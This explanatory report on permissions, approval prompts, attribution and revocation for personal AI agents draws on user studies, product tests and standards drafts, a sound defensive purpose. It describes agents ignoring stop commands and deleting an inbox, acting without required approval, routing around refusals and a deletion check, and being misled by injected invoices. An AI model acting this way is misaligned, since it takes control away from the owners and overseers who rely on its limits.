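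Yue's screenshots show her asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03. It kept running commands, one of which included a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac Mini "like I was defusing a bomb" (Krebs on Security, 2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The researcher Kate Crawford describes it as the entire inbox in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

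### An instruction and an enforced rule

Yue had given the agent an instruction, which is text that the model reads and usually follows. An enforced rule is a check in ordinary software that a tool call has to pass, whatever the model has decided:

```
instruction:    "Ask before deleting" → model → delete call → mail service
enforced rule:  model → delete call → harness pauses it → Yue decides → mail service
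```

Compaction can remove an instruction because it is part of the conversation. The harness stores its rules outside the conversation, so neither compaction nor a stranger's email can change them unless the agent can edit the harness's settings, as a default OpenClaw agent can.

An owner can check whether a rule such as "ask before deleting mail" is enforced. If the agent could delete mail without approval once the rule was missing from the model's context, the rule is only an instruction.

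Yue wanted only suggestions, so the agent did not need permission to delete. If it had held a read-only token, the mail service would have refused every deletion. If she had wanted it to delete messages after she agreed, she could have set OpenClaw to pause its commands for approval, which it does not do by default. Like her first instruction, the chat messages she sent to stop the agent depended on the model complying, and the agent carried on. A reliable stop control ends the program or cuts off its access whether or not the model complies.

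In the April 2026 tests of poisoned OpenClaw agents, a written rule to confirm before acting lowered the success rate of attacks, though many still got through. Users of Claude Code write rules in ordinary language in files such as `CLAUDE.md`. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that this is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because the same model that might misbehave also interprets the rules.

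### Three designs for approval

Once the software pauses an action, a person or an automated system has to decide whether it goes ahead. The main designs differ in who decides and when.

| Design | Who decides | When | In the plumber errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The user | Before each action | Four prompts: search, open, save, reply |
| Automated review | A model, which may pass doubtful cases to the user | Before each action | Perhaps one prompt, for the reply, or none |
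| Standing rules | The user | Before the agent starts | One prompt, if the user allows everything except sending and sets that to "ask" |

Products often combine approval methods. Claude's connectors have a setting for each tool, a kind of standing rule that can lead to a prompt or an automated check. Of the 21 agent products Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked users to approve actions as they came up, 14 let users write policies, and 16 let them set boundaries such as permitted folders.

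Wang, Li and Tian argue that people have to remain part of these decisions, and there are good reasons not to rely on a model alone. A user's request rarely settles every case, and only the user knows some of the missing information. A reviewing model can also be manipulated, possibly by the same text that misled the agent.

They also point out that none of the 21 products used a model to check each action against the user's original request, and treat this as large-scale evidence in favor of human decisions. This argument is weaker because adoption shows what companies chose to build, not how well it protects anyone. Industry practice has also changed since April, and by October Anthropic was making automated review the default in most Claude apps.

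### An experiment with a simulated day

Until August 2026 there was little evidence on how the designs compare when ordinary people use them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested all three designs on 113 US adults, none of whom worked in software.

Each participant supervised the same imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, with no attacker involved. The assistant handled email and a calendar in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon, and tidied up after the trip in the evening. The day's stated goals required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

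In the first group, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions in advance and allowed 8 and passed 10 to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fit none of the categories and ran automatically.

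| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent, including writing rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups allowed the great majority of the required actions, so the groups that blocked more overreach didn't do it by refusing everything.

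The automated review column is weak evidence of how well a model catches overreach in practice. In this test, the model passed all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of the requests. A model that missed some of these actions would have let them through without prompting the participants. Claude's Auto mode also works differently, since it blocks actions it classifies as risky.

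### Why standing rules blocked less

People mostly declined to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 participants chose "ask" for all four categories. Most of the overreach therefore came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of those:

```
245 overreach actions under standing rules
   "never"  →   31 blocked
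   "allow"  →   15 went ahead
   "ask"    →  199 prompts  →  66 refused, 133 approved
```

Participants with standing rules were also more willing than the other groups to approve each of the seven actions. The table shows the percentage of prompts participants approved.

| Action the user had not requested | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88 | 84 | 100 |
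| Add $12 travel insurance | 35 | 50 | 61 |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35 | 36 | 59 |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35 | 41 | 65 |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21 | 30 | 48 |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32 | 39 | 61 |
| Read private messages | 35 | 43 | 74 |

Part of this gap comes from who saw the prompts. Participants who had chosen "never" for private information weren't asked about private messages, so those who were asked had already shown some willingness. But a gap remains when all participants are counted. Ten blocked private data outright, two allowed it, and 17 of the remaining 23 approved the reading of private messages. The agent therefore read the messages for 19 of 35 participants, or 54%, compared with 35% under per-action approval.

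Tiredness is a poor explanation too, because participants with standing rules saw far fewer prompts than those who approved every action. Perhaps people who have just written rules feel they have already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't test this, because Yan compared complete designs and didn't ask participants why they approved.

Every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked all of it without hindering the task. Participants couldn't know this when they wrote their rules, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Before the simulated day began, Yan had also asked participants how the assistant should handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, participants were later prompted about an action for which they had answered "never", and they approved it in 24.

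Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so a user's feeling of control is poor evidence that an approval system is working.

### What the simulated day leaves uncertain

The participants had no money or mail at stake. They received $10 for about 11 minutes of clicking through a story, and it is hard to say which way this affected the results. People may be careless with an imaginary bank account, or they may be more attentive than usual when a study tells them to supervise an assistant and gives them nothing else to do. One short session also can't show how people behave after months of prompts, or how much time standing rules would save once they are written.

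It is debatable whether all seven actions should have been blocked. Yan classed an action as overreach if the day's goals didn't require it, but many people would welcome a call to the airport, and a user who approves one has, at that moment, authorized it. Even with the call excluded, standing rules had the highest approval rate for the other six actions, at 61%, compared with 40% for automated review and 32% for per-action approval.

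The four categories were also very broad. A rule for "send or publish information" has to cover both accepting a calendar invitation and publicly announcing that the house is empty. Someone who chooses "ask" for such a category may want a narrower rule than the screen offers. Yan suggests that software could propose one after a few similar decisions, such as a rule that allows messages to a particular recipient but still asks about new recipients. For the plumber errand, this would be sensible from the second invoice onward.

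Yan added participants to the standing-rules group after the initial recruitment, so not everyone was randomly assigned among the three designs. The result also holds in the original sample, where standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than per-action approval, though only 16 people in that sample had standing rules.

**Matching rules to tools.** A rule about deletion works only if the software knows which tools delete things. The simulated day used fixed labels that Yan had checked, but Yan also built a program that sits between an agent and an MCP server and has a model label each tool from its name, description and inputs. With this program, even a strictly enforced rule depends on the model's judgment about which tools it covers. In tests on hand-labeled tools, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the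 program asked the user about tools it was unsure of, misses fell to 11% and unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. Yan concludes that the labeling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that sets in when people repeatedly face the same kind of prompt. Wang and colleagues describe users turning into "OK-button machines" and note that a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts. Clicking "always allow", a common remedy, stops the prompts but also widens the agent's authority, and products rarely have a way to narrow it again.

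In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who use agents at work how they handle these requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The table shows some of what those 107 reported about themselves.

| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
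| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Looks harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges | 76.6% |
| Would never grant access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |

Carelessness is probably underreported, since few people like to admit that they approve requests without reading them. One interviewee said of repeated requests, "after that, I stopped caring", and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. But the answers also show people saving their attention for requests that could do damage, which is reasonable because their attention is limited. This suggests that a system that rarely asks for approval before reading data, and asks more often before deleting it, would suit how people already work.

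These percentages are not a reliable guide to what owners of personal assistants think. The respondents were programmers talking mainly about coding agents, and most of them said they would never let an agent act on their email, which owners of mail agents already do.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. This rate alone doesn't show fatigue, though it is often taken as a sign of it, because a careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were harmless. To tell whether users were careless, we would need to know how many of the approved requests should have been refused. Yan's experiment is more informative here because the researcher knew which actions the task required.

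*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that learns from a user's past answers to predict which data the user would let an agent see, so that the user has fewer requests to answer. If the user gave earlier approvals out of habit or because of a deadline, the predictions will reflect that rather than the user's preferences. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference.

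A refusal can also be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex while using it in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. Even if the harness enforced every refusal, each one blocked only a single call. The user may have meant "don't do this at all", but the model receives that wider meaning only as an instruction. For example, an agent that can't delete messages through its mail tool may try to delete them in the browser. An owner who wants to rule out the result has to block every route to it or withhold the authority it requires.

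*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compares more designs than Yan's experiment, but with simulated users instead of human participants. Its test platform includes six permission assistants, and some of the simulated users grow tired of prompts. User input improved privacy and security, and automated help reduced mental effort. No design was best in every setting. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, which didn't always suit later cases. Simulated users can show how a design responds to a given amount of fatigue, but not how quickly real people tire.

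### How five commercial agents asked in mid-2026

A company that wants fewer approval prompts can let software make more of the decisions, but users then need to know when it does. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They set up new accounts, gave each agent a few permissions, and tried the same tasks under every available setting.

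| Agent, May and June 2026 | What the user could set | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | It sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, including deletion | The user couldn't withdraw access from an existing session |
| ChatGPT, in ordinary chats | Approval of each action | The user couldn't approve anything in advance |
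| Codex | Prompts, or automated review, which was off by default | Automated review covered every tool in the session |
| ChatGPT's agent mode | Nothing | It used Gmail freely through its remote browser |

The Claude result is relevant to the difference between an instruction and a rule. Claude created an email draft without asking, even though draft creation was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log contained a tool call with the note `approvalRequired: false`. When asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

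They conclude that a model was sometimes deciding on the user's behalf, and that the user couldn't turn this off without blocking the tool. The log shows clearly that no approval took place. Claude's explanation is much weaker evidence of why, since a model can give a plausible but wrong account of its behavior. The harm was also slight, because the user had asked for a draft and could delete it. But a setting called "Needs approval" looks like an enforced rule, and here it left room for the model's judgment. A user who relied on it for an action that was harder to undo would have had no warning.

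In Cowork, a new session didn't inherit an old one's access to a folder, but the old session stayed in the history and regained its access when someone reopened it. The only lasting ways to revoke access that Michael and Roesner found were using the operating system's own controls, where available, and removing the app. ChatGPT's agent mode could reach Gmail in its browser without the approval that ChatGPT required in an ordinary chat, so users had no approval to revoke.

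Several of these products have changed since the tests:

- **Claude.** Auto mode, the new default, makes automated approval visible, and also much more common. By December some tools had an "Always ask" setting, which was not among the three options in the tests.
- **Claude Cowork.** The version current in late November works only in the cloud, so the finding about folders may not apply to it.
- **ChatGPT.** By December ChatGPT could approve minor actions itself in ordinary chats. Lockdown Mode turns agent mode off, which still gives the user no way to permit some of its actions and forbid others.

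None of these changes shows whether "Needs approval" now always produces a prompt. A user can check by choosing that setting, asking Claude for a harmless draft and seeing whether it pauses.

Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 permission systems from researchers and independent developers, among them MiniScope, Progent and PRUDENTIA. Twelve reduced the work of setting permissions, eleven defined permissions in a mathematically precise way, and twelve enforced them predictably, through ordinary software or the user's own decisions. None fully achieved all three. These systems tend to be stronger than the commercial agents at enforcing permissions, but only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

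OpenClaw was not among the five agents. By default, it runs commands without an approval prompt. If the owner turns approvals on, the harness enforces them, but the prompt shows a command that many owners won't be able to understand.

### Approving the exact effect

An approval prompt protects the user only if it describes what will happen. Suppose a manipulated agent tries to send a reply to the plumber with a blind copy to an outsider, and the prompt shows the agent's summary, "Reply to the plumber about Friday's payment". The summary is true but omits the blind copy, so a careful user would approve the email.

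Effect binding means that the user approves the exact action, and the software then carries out that action and no other. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare it to a European rule for online payments. The code that approves a payment has to be tied to the amount and recipient that the payer sees, so that nobody can use it for a different payment. They built a program called Agent Step-Up to test the idea with agents. For the plumber's reply it would work like this:

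1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't change.
2. The gateway turns the call into a standard description of the effect, with every recipient, the text and any attachment. It computes a digest, a short code that changes if any part of the description changes.
3. The gateway shows a card on the user's phone, built from that description. The agent's own explanation appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
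4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message tied to the digest, using a key that the agent can't reach.
5. The gateway sends the reply exactly as described, once. If the agent comes back with different details, the gateway refuses.

In October 2026 the researchers had 15 current language models act as approvers. The models judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones, sometimes from the agent's description and sometimes from the gateway's card. They caught 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the description and 98% when they saw the card. In one case, an agent that was supposed to email a report to the user's boss added a hidden recipient. All 15 models approved the request when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card.

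The card also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none when they worked from the description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text instead of real message bodies, and the models objected to sending it. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%.

Binding each approval to one exact action also stopped hostile agents from changing the details after the user had agreed. In the tests, agents could always do this when an approval covered a whole session, but never with the gateway. Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval functions in tools that developers use to build agents, and found that the details could change between approval and execution in four of the eight cases where they could measure it.

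They reviewed OpenClaw's October release by reading its code, without running it. Its approval card reveals hidden characters and limits the length of what it shows, and its "allow always" option applies to a specific command in a specific folder. They consider it a good example of how to display a request. They did not run their tests on Claude Code or Codex, so the results can't be used to rank OpenClaw against those agents. ChatGPT's email prompt came close to the right kind of display in June 2026, when a reviewer could open the exact message before clicking "Allow". Full effect binding would also need a guarantee that nothing could alter the message after the click.

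No people took part in these experiments. Where the researchers needed an approver, they simulated one with assumed error rates. The results depended heavily on whether this simulated user was assumed to believe the agent's explanation. When the agent lied about its action and the user compared the card with the task, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with the card, compared with 54% with the agent's description. If the user believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen, the rate stayed at 54% even with the card. Removing the explanation lowered it to 5%. Designers might therefore do better to leave the agent's explanation off the card, even though users may want to know why the agent is asking.

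The separate phone brought no measurable benefit over a trustworthy display on the agent's own machine, but the experiments never tested the situation the phone is for, in which an attacker takes over that display. An agent could also still wear the simulated user down by asking repeatedly, which won an approval in 45% to 60% of trials with limits on the number of requests and in every trial without them.

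Effect binding would probably have helped Robb, because a card with Muse's exact reply would have shown him his address before the buyer received it. It would have helped less in Yan's experiment, where participants saw accurate descriptions in plain language and still approved much of the overreach. The fake plumber's invoice is an even harder case, because the card would correctly show a reply to the outsider's address and the user would have to notice that it isn't the plumber's. Agent Step-Up can flag a recipient the user has never written to before, but often the user hasn't written to the real plumber before either.

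## Attribution and revocation: showing who acted and withdrawing access

When Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" to the buyer of Matt Robb's keyboard, it used Robb's account, so the buyer had good reason to think Robb wrote the message. If an owner later disputes a message like this, someone has to determine from records whether the owner, the agent or a third party sent it. How reliably the records show this depends largely on whether the agent acts under the owner's identity or its own.

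### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for a program to act for a person. Under impersonation, the program receives some of the person's rights, and the service can't tell the program from the person. Under delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the service can see that the program is acting for the person.

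Suppose the agent receives a token for the plumber errand. With invented names and most fields left out, an impersonation token might contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "owner@mail.example",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "read send"
}
```

A delegation token adds the `act` claim, which names the actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "owner@mail.example",
  "aud": "mail-service",
  "scope": "read send",
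  "act": { "sub": "assistant@agents.example" }
}
```

In both tokens, `sub` is the person whose rights the token carries and `aud` is the service that should accept it. Both permit the same operations, so delegation doesn't reduce what an agent can do. Only the second token lets the mail service record that the assistant sent the reply on the owner's behalf.

To get a delegation token, a program sends the authorization server one token that represents the user and another that represents itself. Without the second token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, and even with it, the server may leave the actor out of the token it issues. If the assistant hands the reply to a separate mail agent, a new token can name the mail agent as the current actor and the assistant as an earlier one. The service must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, but it can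 keep them as a history.

An ordinary connector falls between the two. Google issues the token to a registered program, so Google can tell that a request came through Claude's connector even if the token has no `act` claim. But the program's identifier is the same whether the user asked for that exact email or the agent decided to send it.

### What each party can see after the errand

Suppose the plumber complains about a strange reply, and the owner wants to know who sent it. Gmail users can see how someone accessed their mailbox, such as through a browser or mail program, and the last 10 IP addresses with their approximate locations, according to Google's *Last account activity*. Android Authority notes that a program the user has connected appears as an "Authorized Application", and Technipages adds that the details can include the program's name.

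This list covers access, not individual actions. It might show that Claude's connector accessed the mailbox on the morning of the reply, but not that the connector sent the reply. The table compares what each party could see in four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Mail service | Vendor | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | An authorized program at the vendor's IP address | The request, tool calls and approvals | The chat, the sent email and the program's entry in the activity list |
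| Logged-in browser | A browser session | The request and the agent's actions in the browser | The chat, the sent email and a browser entry |
| Self-hosted agent with the user's password | A mail program at the user's own IP address | The model's provider sees the text it processes | The agent's transcript, the sent email and a mail program's entry |
| Agent with its own account | A separate account | The same as for a connector, if a vendor runs the agent | The agent's own sent mail and activity list |

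The entries in the vendor column follow from how each arrangement works. They don't show how long a company keeps the text it receives or whether the user can get a copy.

Attribution is hardest when an agent works in the owner's own browser, because both then reach Gmail from the same device and address, in the same session. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that businesses may struggle to distinguish a consumer's agent from the consumer, especially if the two share credentials. It also warns that local agents running under a user's account undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove that someone did what they now deny.

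A separate account avoids most of this. For Claude Tag, a beta product that lets members of an organization use Claude in shared chat channels, Anthropic's *Connect Google Drive, Calendar, and Gmail* tells administrators to sign in with a dedicated Google account instead of their own. That account can't open anyone's files until somebody shares them with it, and Google's audit log records its activity under its own identity. However, anyone in a channel where the connector is on can ask Claude to read what the account can see, so the log would show that Claude opened a file but not who asked. The organization would have to check the chat to find that out.

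Claude Tag also supports a service account, an identity that Google issues to software. For Gmail, Anthropic tells the administrator to enter the address of a user for the service account to impersonate. Google calls this feature "domain-wide delegation", but in the token standard's terms it is closer to impersonation. An administrator who chose a service account to keep the agent's actions separate could end up with an agent that acts in an employee's name.

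### Who can alter the records

A record is much less useful in a dispute if one of the parties could have changed it. The records of the plumber errand differ a lot in this respect:

- **Gmail's activity list.** Google keeps it, and an agent with a Gmail token has no permission to edit it.
- **The sent email.** An agent with `gmail.modify` can move its own sent message to the trash, so the most obvious record is also one that the agent can hide.
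- **The vendor's chat history.** The vendor controls it, which is a problem if the dispute is about whether the vendor's software worked.
- **OpenClaw's transcript.** It sits on the owner's computer, where a default agent can change or delete it with a command. The owner can too, so it would be weak evidence in a dispute between the owner and a bank.

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the service keep separate records linked by a shared identifier. For the plumber errand, the user's software would record the request and any approval, the agent would record its tool calls, and the mail service would record the email it received. A manipulated agent could falsify its own record, but that record would then not match the other two.

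They argue that the records an agent keeps about itself can't provide non-repudiation to a third party, so an independent service should sign and store them. The service could also enter them in an append-only log. This would prove that a record existed at a certain time, but not that it was accurate. For evidence of accuracy, they suggest attestation, which is signed information about the software that produced the record.

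### Why a log entry doesn't identify the cause

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, list what an audit record should contain at a minimum. The list includes the agent, the person it acted for, the service, the action, the decision to allow it and the time. Suppose the agent finds the outsider's fake invoice and replies to it. A simplified record might be:

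```
agent        assistant@agents.example
acting for   owner@mail.example
service      mail
action       send reply to billing@outsider.example
decision     reviewer: pass to owner; owner: approved
time         10:04
```

Every line in the record could be true without settling who caused the email. The outsider supplied the address, the model used it, an automated reviewer failed to block the email, and the owner approved it. Any of them could have stopped the email by choosing differently. The record shows the order of events, but not how much the outsider's text influenced the model or whether the owner read the address. Whether approving the email makes the owner legally responsible is a separate question.

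An investigator could learn more by rerunning the task several times without the outsider's email. If the agent wrote to the real plumber in those runs, the fake invoice probably caused the original error. The investigator would need the exact text the model received, including its memory files as they were at the time, but a harness that compacts conversations may not have kept it.

Kasselman and colleagues say that a confirmation in the agent's own interface isn't sufficient authorization. They want the authorization server to obtain the user's approval itself, for example through a notification on the user's phone. The server would then have evidence of the approval that doesn't depend on the agent's account. That evidence wouldn't show that the user understood the request, though, and NIST cautions that people who approve requests by reflex undermine the accountability that approval should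 provide.

### Which parties an action requires

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies which parties have to take part before an action can happen. It calls each party with authority of its own a principal, such as the user, the assistant that carries out the work, or a model that reviews the assistant's requests. A minimal sufficient coalition is a group of principals that can bring about an outcome, but couldn't if any member were missing.

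For the reply to the plumber, the coalitions might be:

```
connector, user must approve      {assistant, user}
connector, automated review       {assistant, reviewer}
OpenClaw, default settings        {assistant}
```

If the first assistant can also send email without approval through a browser logged in to Gmail, the connector's approval setting no longer guarantees that the user took part in sending an email.

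In September 2026, the researchers applied this method to 13 configurations of three programming agents (Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI). They used 599 outcomes, such as reading a file of credentials or deleting a file outside the project folder. The table gives the results for Codex.

| Codex setting | Possible outcomes | Assistant alone | Assistant and a reviewer | Average parties needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
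| Ask for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 (the user) | 1.47 |
| Approve for me | 597 | 318 | 279 (a model) | 1.47 |
| Full access | 599 | 599 | 0 | 1.00 |

The average number of parties per outcome in the first two settings is (318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597. The main effect of giving Codex full access was to remove the second party from 279 outcomes. It added only two new outcomes.

Setting names were misleading in OpenCode too. Its Plan mode blocks the main agent's normal editing tool but leaves it a command line, so the assistant could on its own achieve the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the command line, which reduced the possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

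An additional agent is a check only if the action can't happen without it. Codex can start further assistants, but each has the same authority as the first, so adding them increases the number of parties that can act alone. Gemini CLI's optional model review did add a check, because nearly every outcome then required one more party. In Codex's "Approve for me" setting, however, the reviewing model could also achieve 134 outcomes by itself.

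Chen and colleagues also found a way around Codex's check on commands that force a deletion. The assistant could start a permitted command-line session and send the command through it, and Codex didn't check again. This let the assistant delete files inside the project folder without a reviewer, though the sandbox still blocked deletions outside it. OpenCode had a similar gap and no sandbox, so its assistant could delete files outside the folder without a reviewer. The researchers reported the problems privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September.

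This kind of analysis helps to interpret a log. A sent email is evidence that the user approved something if it couldn't have gone out without the user's participation, but not if the assistant could have sent it alone. The method measures what parties can do, not what they are likely to do, so it counts a careless reviewer the same as a careful one. If the researchers missed a route to an outcome, that outcome may need fewer parties than they found. The outsider who wrote the fake invoice doesn't appear in any coalition because nobody gave them authority, even though the email wouldn't have gone to that address without them.

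### Agent identity: the standards and the drafts

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and other internet standards, has already approved the token exchange standard, although its formal status is "Proposed Standard". The standard doesn't require any service to use the `act` claim. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that existing specifications don't define a consistent way to represent an actor across different kinds of token. Kasselman and colleagues, for example, put the agent's identity in the `client_id` field and the user's in `sub`.

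Most of the work specific to AI agents is still in draft. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues has gone furthest at the IETF. By September 2026, a working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own draft. McGuinness's proposal, Kuehlewind and Birkholz's audit architecture, and Liu and Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), which addresses evidence of user consent, all began as individual submissions. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

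The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains identity standards, has two relevant groups. The foundation's *Artificial Intelligence Identity Management Community Group* describes a forum that collects use cases and looks for gaps but doesn't write standards. A separate working group writes them, and in June OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that it had approved two drafts. One covers what should happen when an action needs someone's approval first, and the other covers authorization for MCP tools.

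NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked how to log agents' actions in tamper-proof records and how to tie those actions to a person's authorization. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) counts over 600 formal responses. Respondents to a separate NIST consultation on agent security agreed that the agency's digital identity guidelines were a foundation but incomplete for agents, according to *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026). In November, NIST's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the project as soliciting comments, with a project description to come.

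Owners of personal agents will probably wait longest. Booth and colleagues focus on businesses, which have more control over their agents, and may address agents used by individuals later. NIST says that work on credentials that tie an agent to its user is still early, and that people will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### Revocation after a compromise

Revocation means withdrawing access that someone granted earlier. If an owner suspects that an outsider has manipulated the agent or stolen its credentials, switching the agent off is a good start, but it doesn't disable copied credentials. The owner would then need to do the following, preferably from a different device:

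1. **Remove the connection at the mail provider.** Disconnecting Gmail in Claude should stop Claude from using it. Removing Claude's access in the Google account also tells Google to stop honoring the authorization, which matters if a thief has the token.
2. **Save the records.** Reinstalling OpenClaw could destroy the transcripts that show what happened. Gmail's list of 10 IP addresses may also change as the owner signs in from other places.
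3. **End open sessions.** Ask Leo!'s *What is Last Account Activity in Gmail?* advises signing out of any session the owner doesn't recognize and then changing the password. If the agent used the owner's browser, its session looks like the owner's, so it is safer to sign out everywhere.
4. **Replace stored keys.** Each key needs replacing at the service that issued it, because deleting OpenClaw's credential files leaves any copies valid. This includes the key for the model and the login for the chat app.
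5. **Check the account itself.** gHacks' *Gmail's account activity reveals browser details now* recommends changing application passwords, which are separate passwords for programs such as mail clients, and looking for unauthorized forwarding or filter rules.
6. **Clean the agent's memory before reconnecting it.**

Revoking a token may not take effect everywhere at once. Some services check a token's signature and expiry themselves instead of asking the server that issued it, so they may accept a revoked access token until it expires. Access may also continue after a token exchange. Jones and colleagues explain that exchanging one token for another doesn't tightly link the two, so revoking the first doesn't automatically revoke the second.

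Kasselman and colleagues prefer credentials that expire quickly to explicit revocation. They also describe signals that one service can send to notify others that a session or account is no longer trustworthy, so that they stop using saved tokens. Both would help an owner who doesn't notice a theft for several days. An agent that works overnight, though, still needs something to keep issuing it new credentials, and the owner has to be able to stop that too.

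The work of revocation differs considerably between the arrangements.

| Arrangement | How to cut off mail access | Effect on the owner | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connector | Remove one authorization | Other programs keep working | The vendor's memory and synced data |
| Logged-in browser | End every session | The owner has to log in again | Changes to account settings, the vendor's memory |
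| Self-hosted agent with the user's password | Change the password, end sessions and replace application passwords | Other programs that use the password stop working | Memory files, and keys to other services |
| Agent with its own account | Suspend that account | The owner's mailbox keeps working | Whatever others shared with or sent to the agent |

A connector is the easiest to cut off, but a vendor's controls can be incomplete. In one case, a Cowork session regained access to a folder after the user reopened it. The owner of a self-hosted agent knows where its memory files are and can delete them directly, but it is harder to find every credential the agent could read, including keys pasted into a chat. The search is much easier if the owner has kept a list of the agent's credentials from the start.

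Revoking access can't take back information that has already left the owner's accounts. The owner can replace a password or token found in stolen mail, as Cloudflare did after the Drift theft, but can't make a medical history or a letter private again. Robb can revoke Muse's permission to answer Marketplace messages, but the buyer will still know his address.

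## Responsibility: who answers for harm

Revoking an agent's access can stop further harm, but someone still has to bear the loss that has already happened. Suppose the owner has also given the agent access to a bank account, and the agent pays a fake $400 plumber's invoice sent by the outsider. The outsider caused the loss on purpose but may be impossible to find. The vendor has a record of the agent's tool calls, so it may be able to explain the loss, but it may still owe nothing. Liability, the legal duty to compensate, doesn't always depend on fault. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful.

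Explaining the loss may require records from the user's device and account and from the AI provider, as ComplexDiscovery's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Amazon Injunction* notes. The table shows how six parties might have contributed to the $400 payment.

| Party | With OpenClaw | Possible part in the payment |
|---|---|---|
| User | The owner | Gave the agent access to the mailbox and the bank |
| Harness author | The OpenClaw project | Chose defaults under which commands run without a prompt |
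| Model provider | A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI | Supplied a model that believed the invoice |
| Skill author | Often a stranger on ClawHub | Wrote the instructions for making payments |
| Account service | The mail provider and the bank | Delivered the email and accepted the payment |
| Attacker | The outsider | Sent the invoice and received the money |

With a vendor's connector, one company usually writes the harness and supplies the model, so the user at least knows where to complain.

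### Contract terms

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the program. The licence provides the software without any warranty and disclaims the authors' liability for damages. An owner whose agent empties a mailbox is therefore unlikely to succeed with a contract claim against the project.

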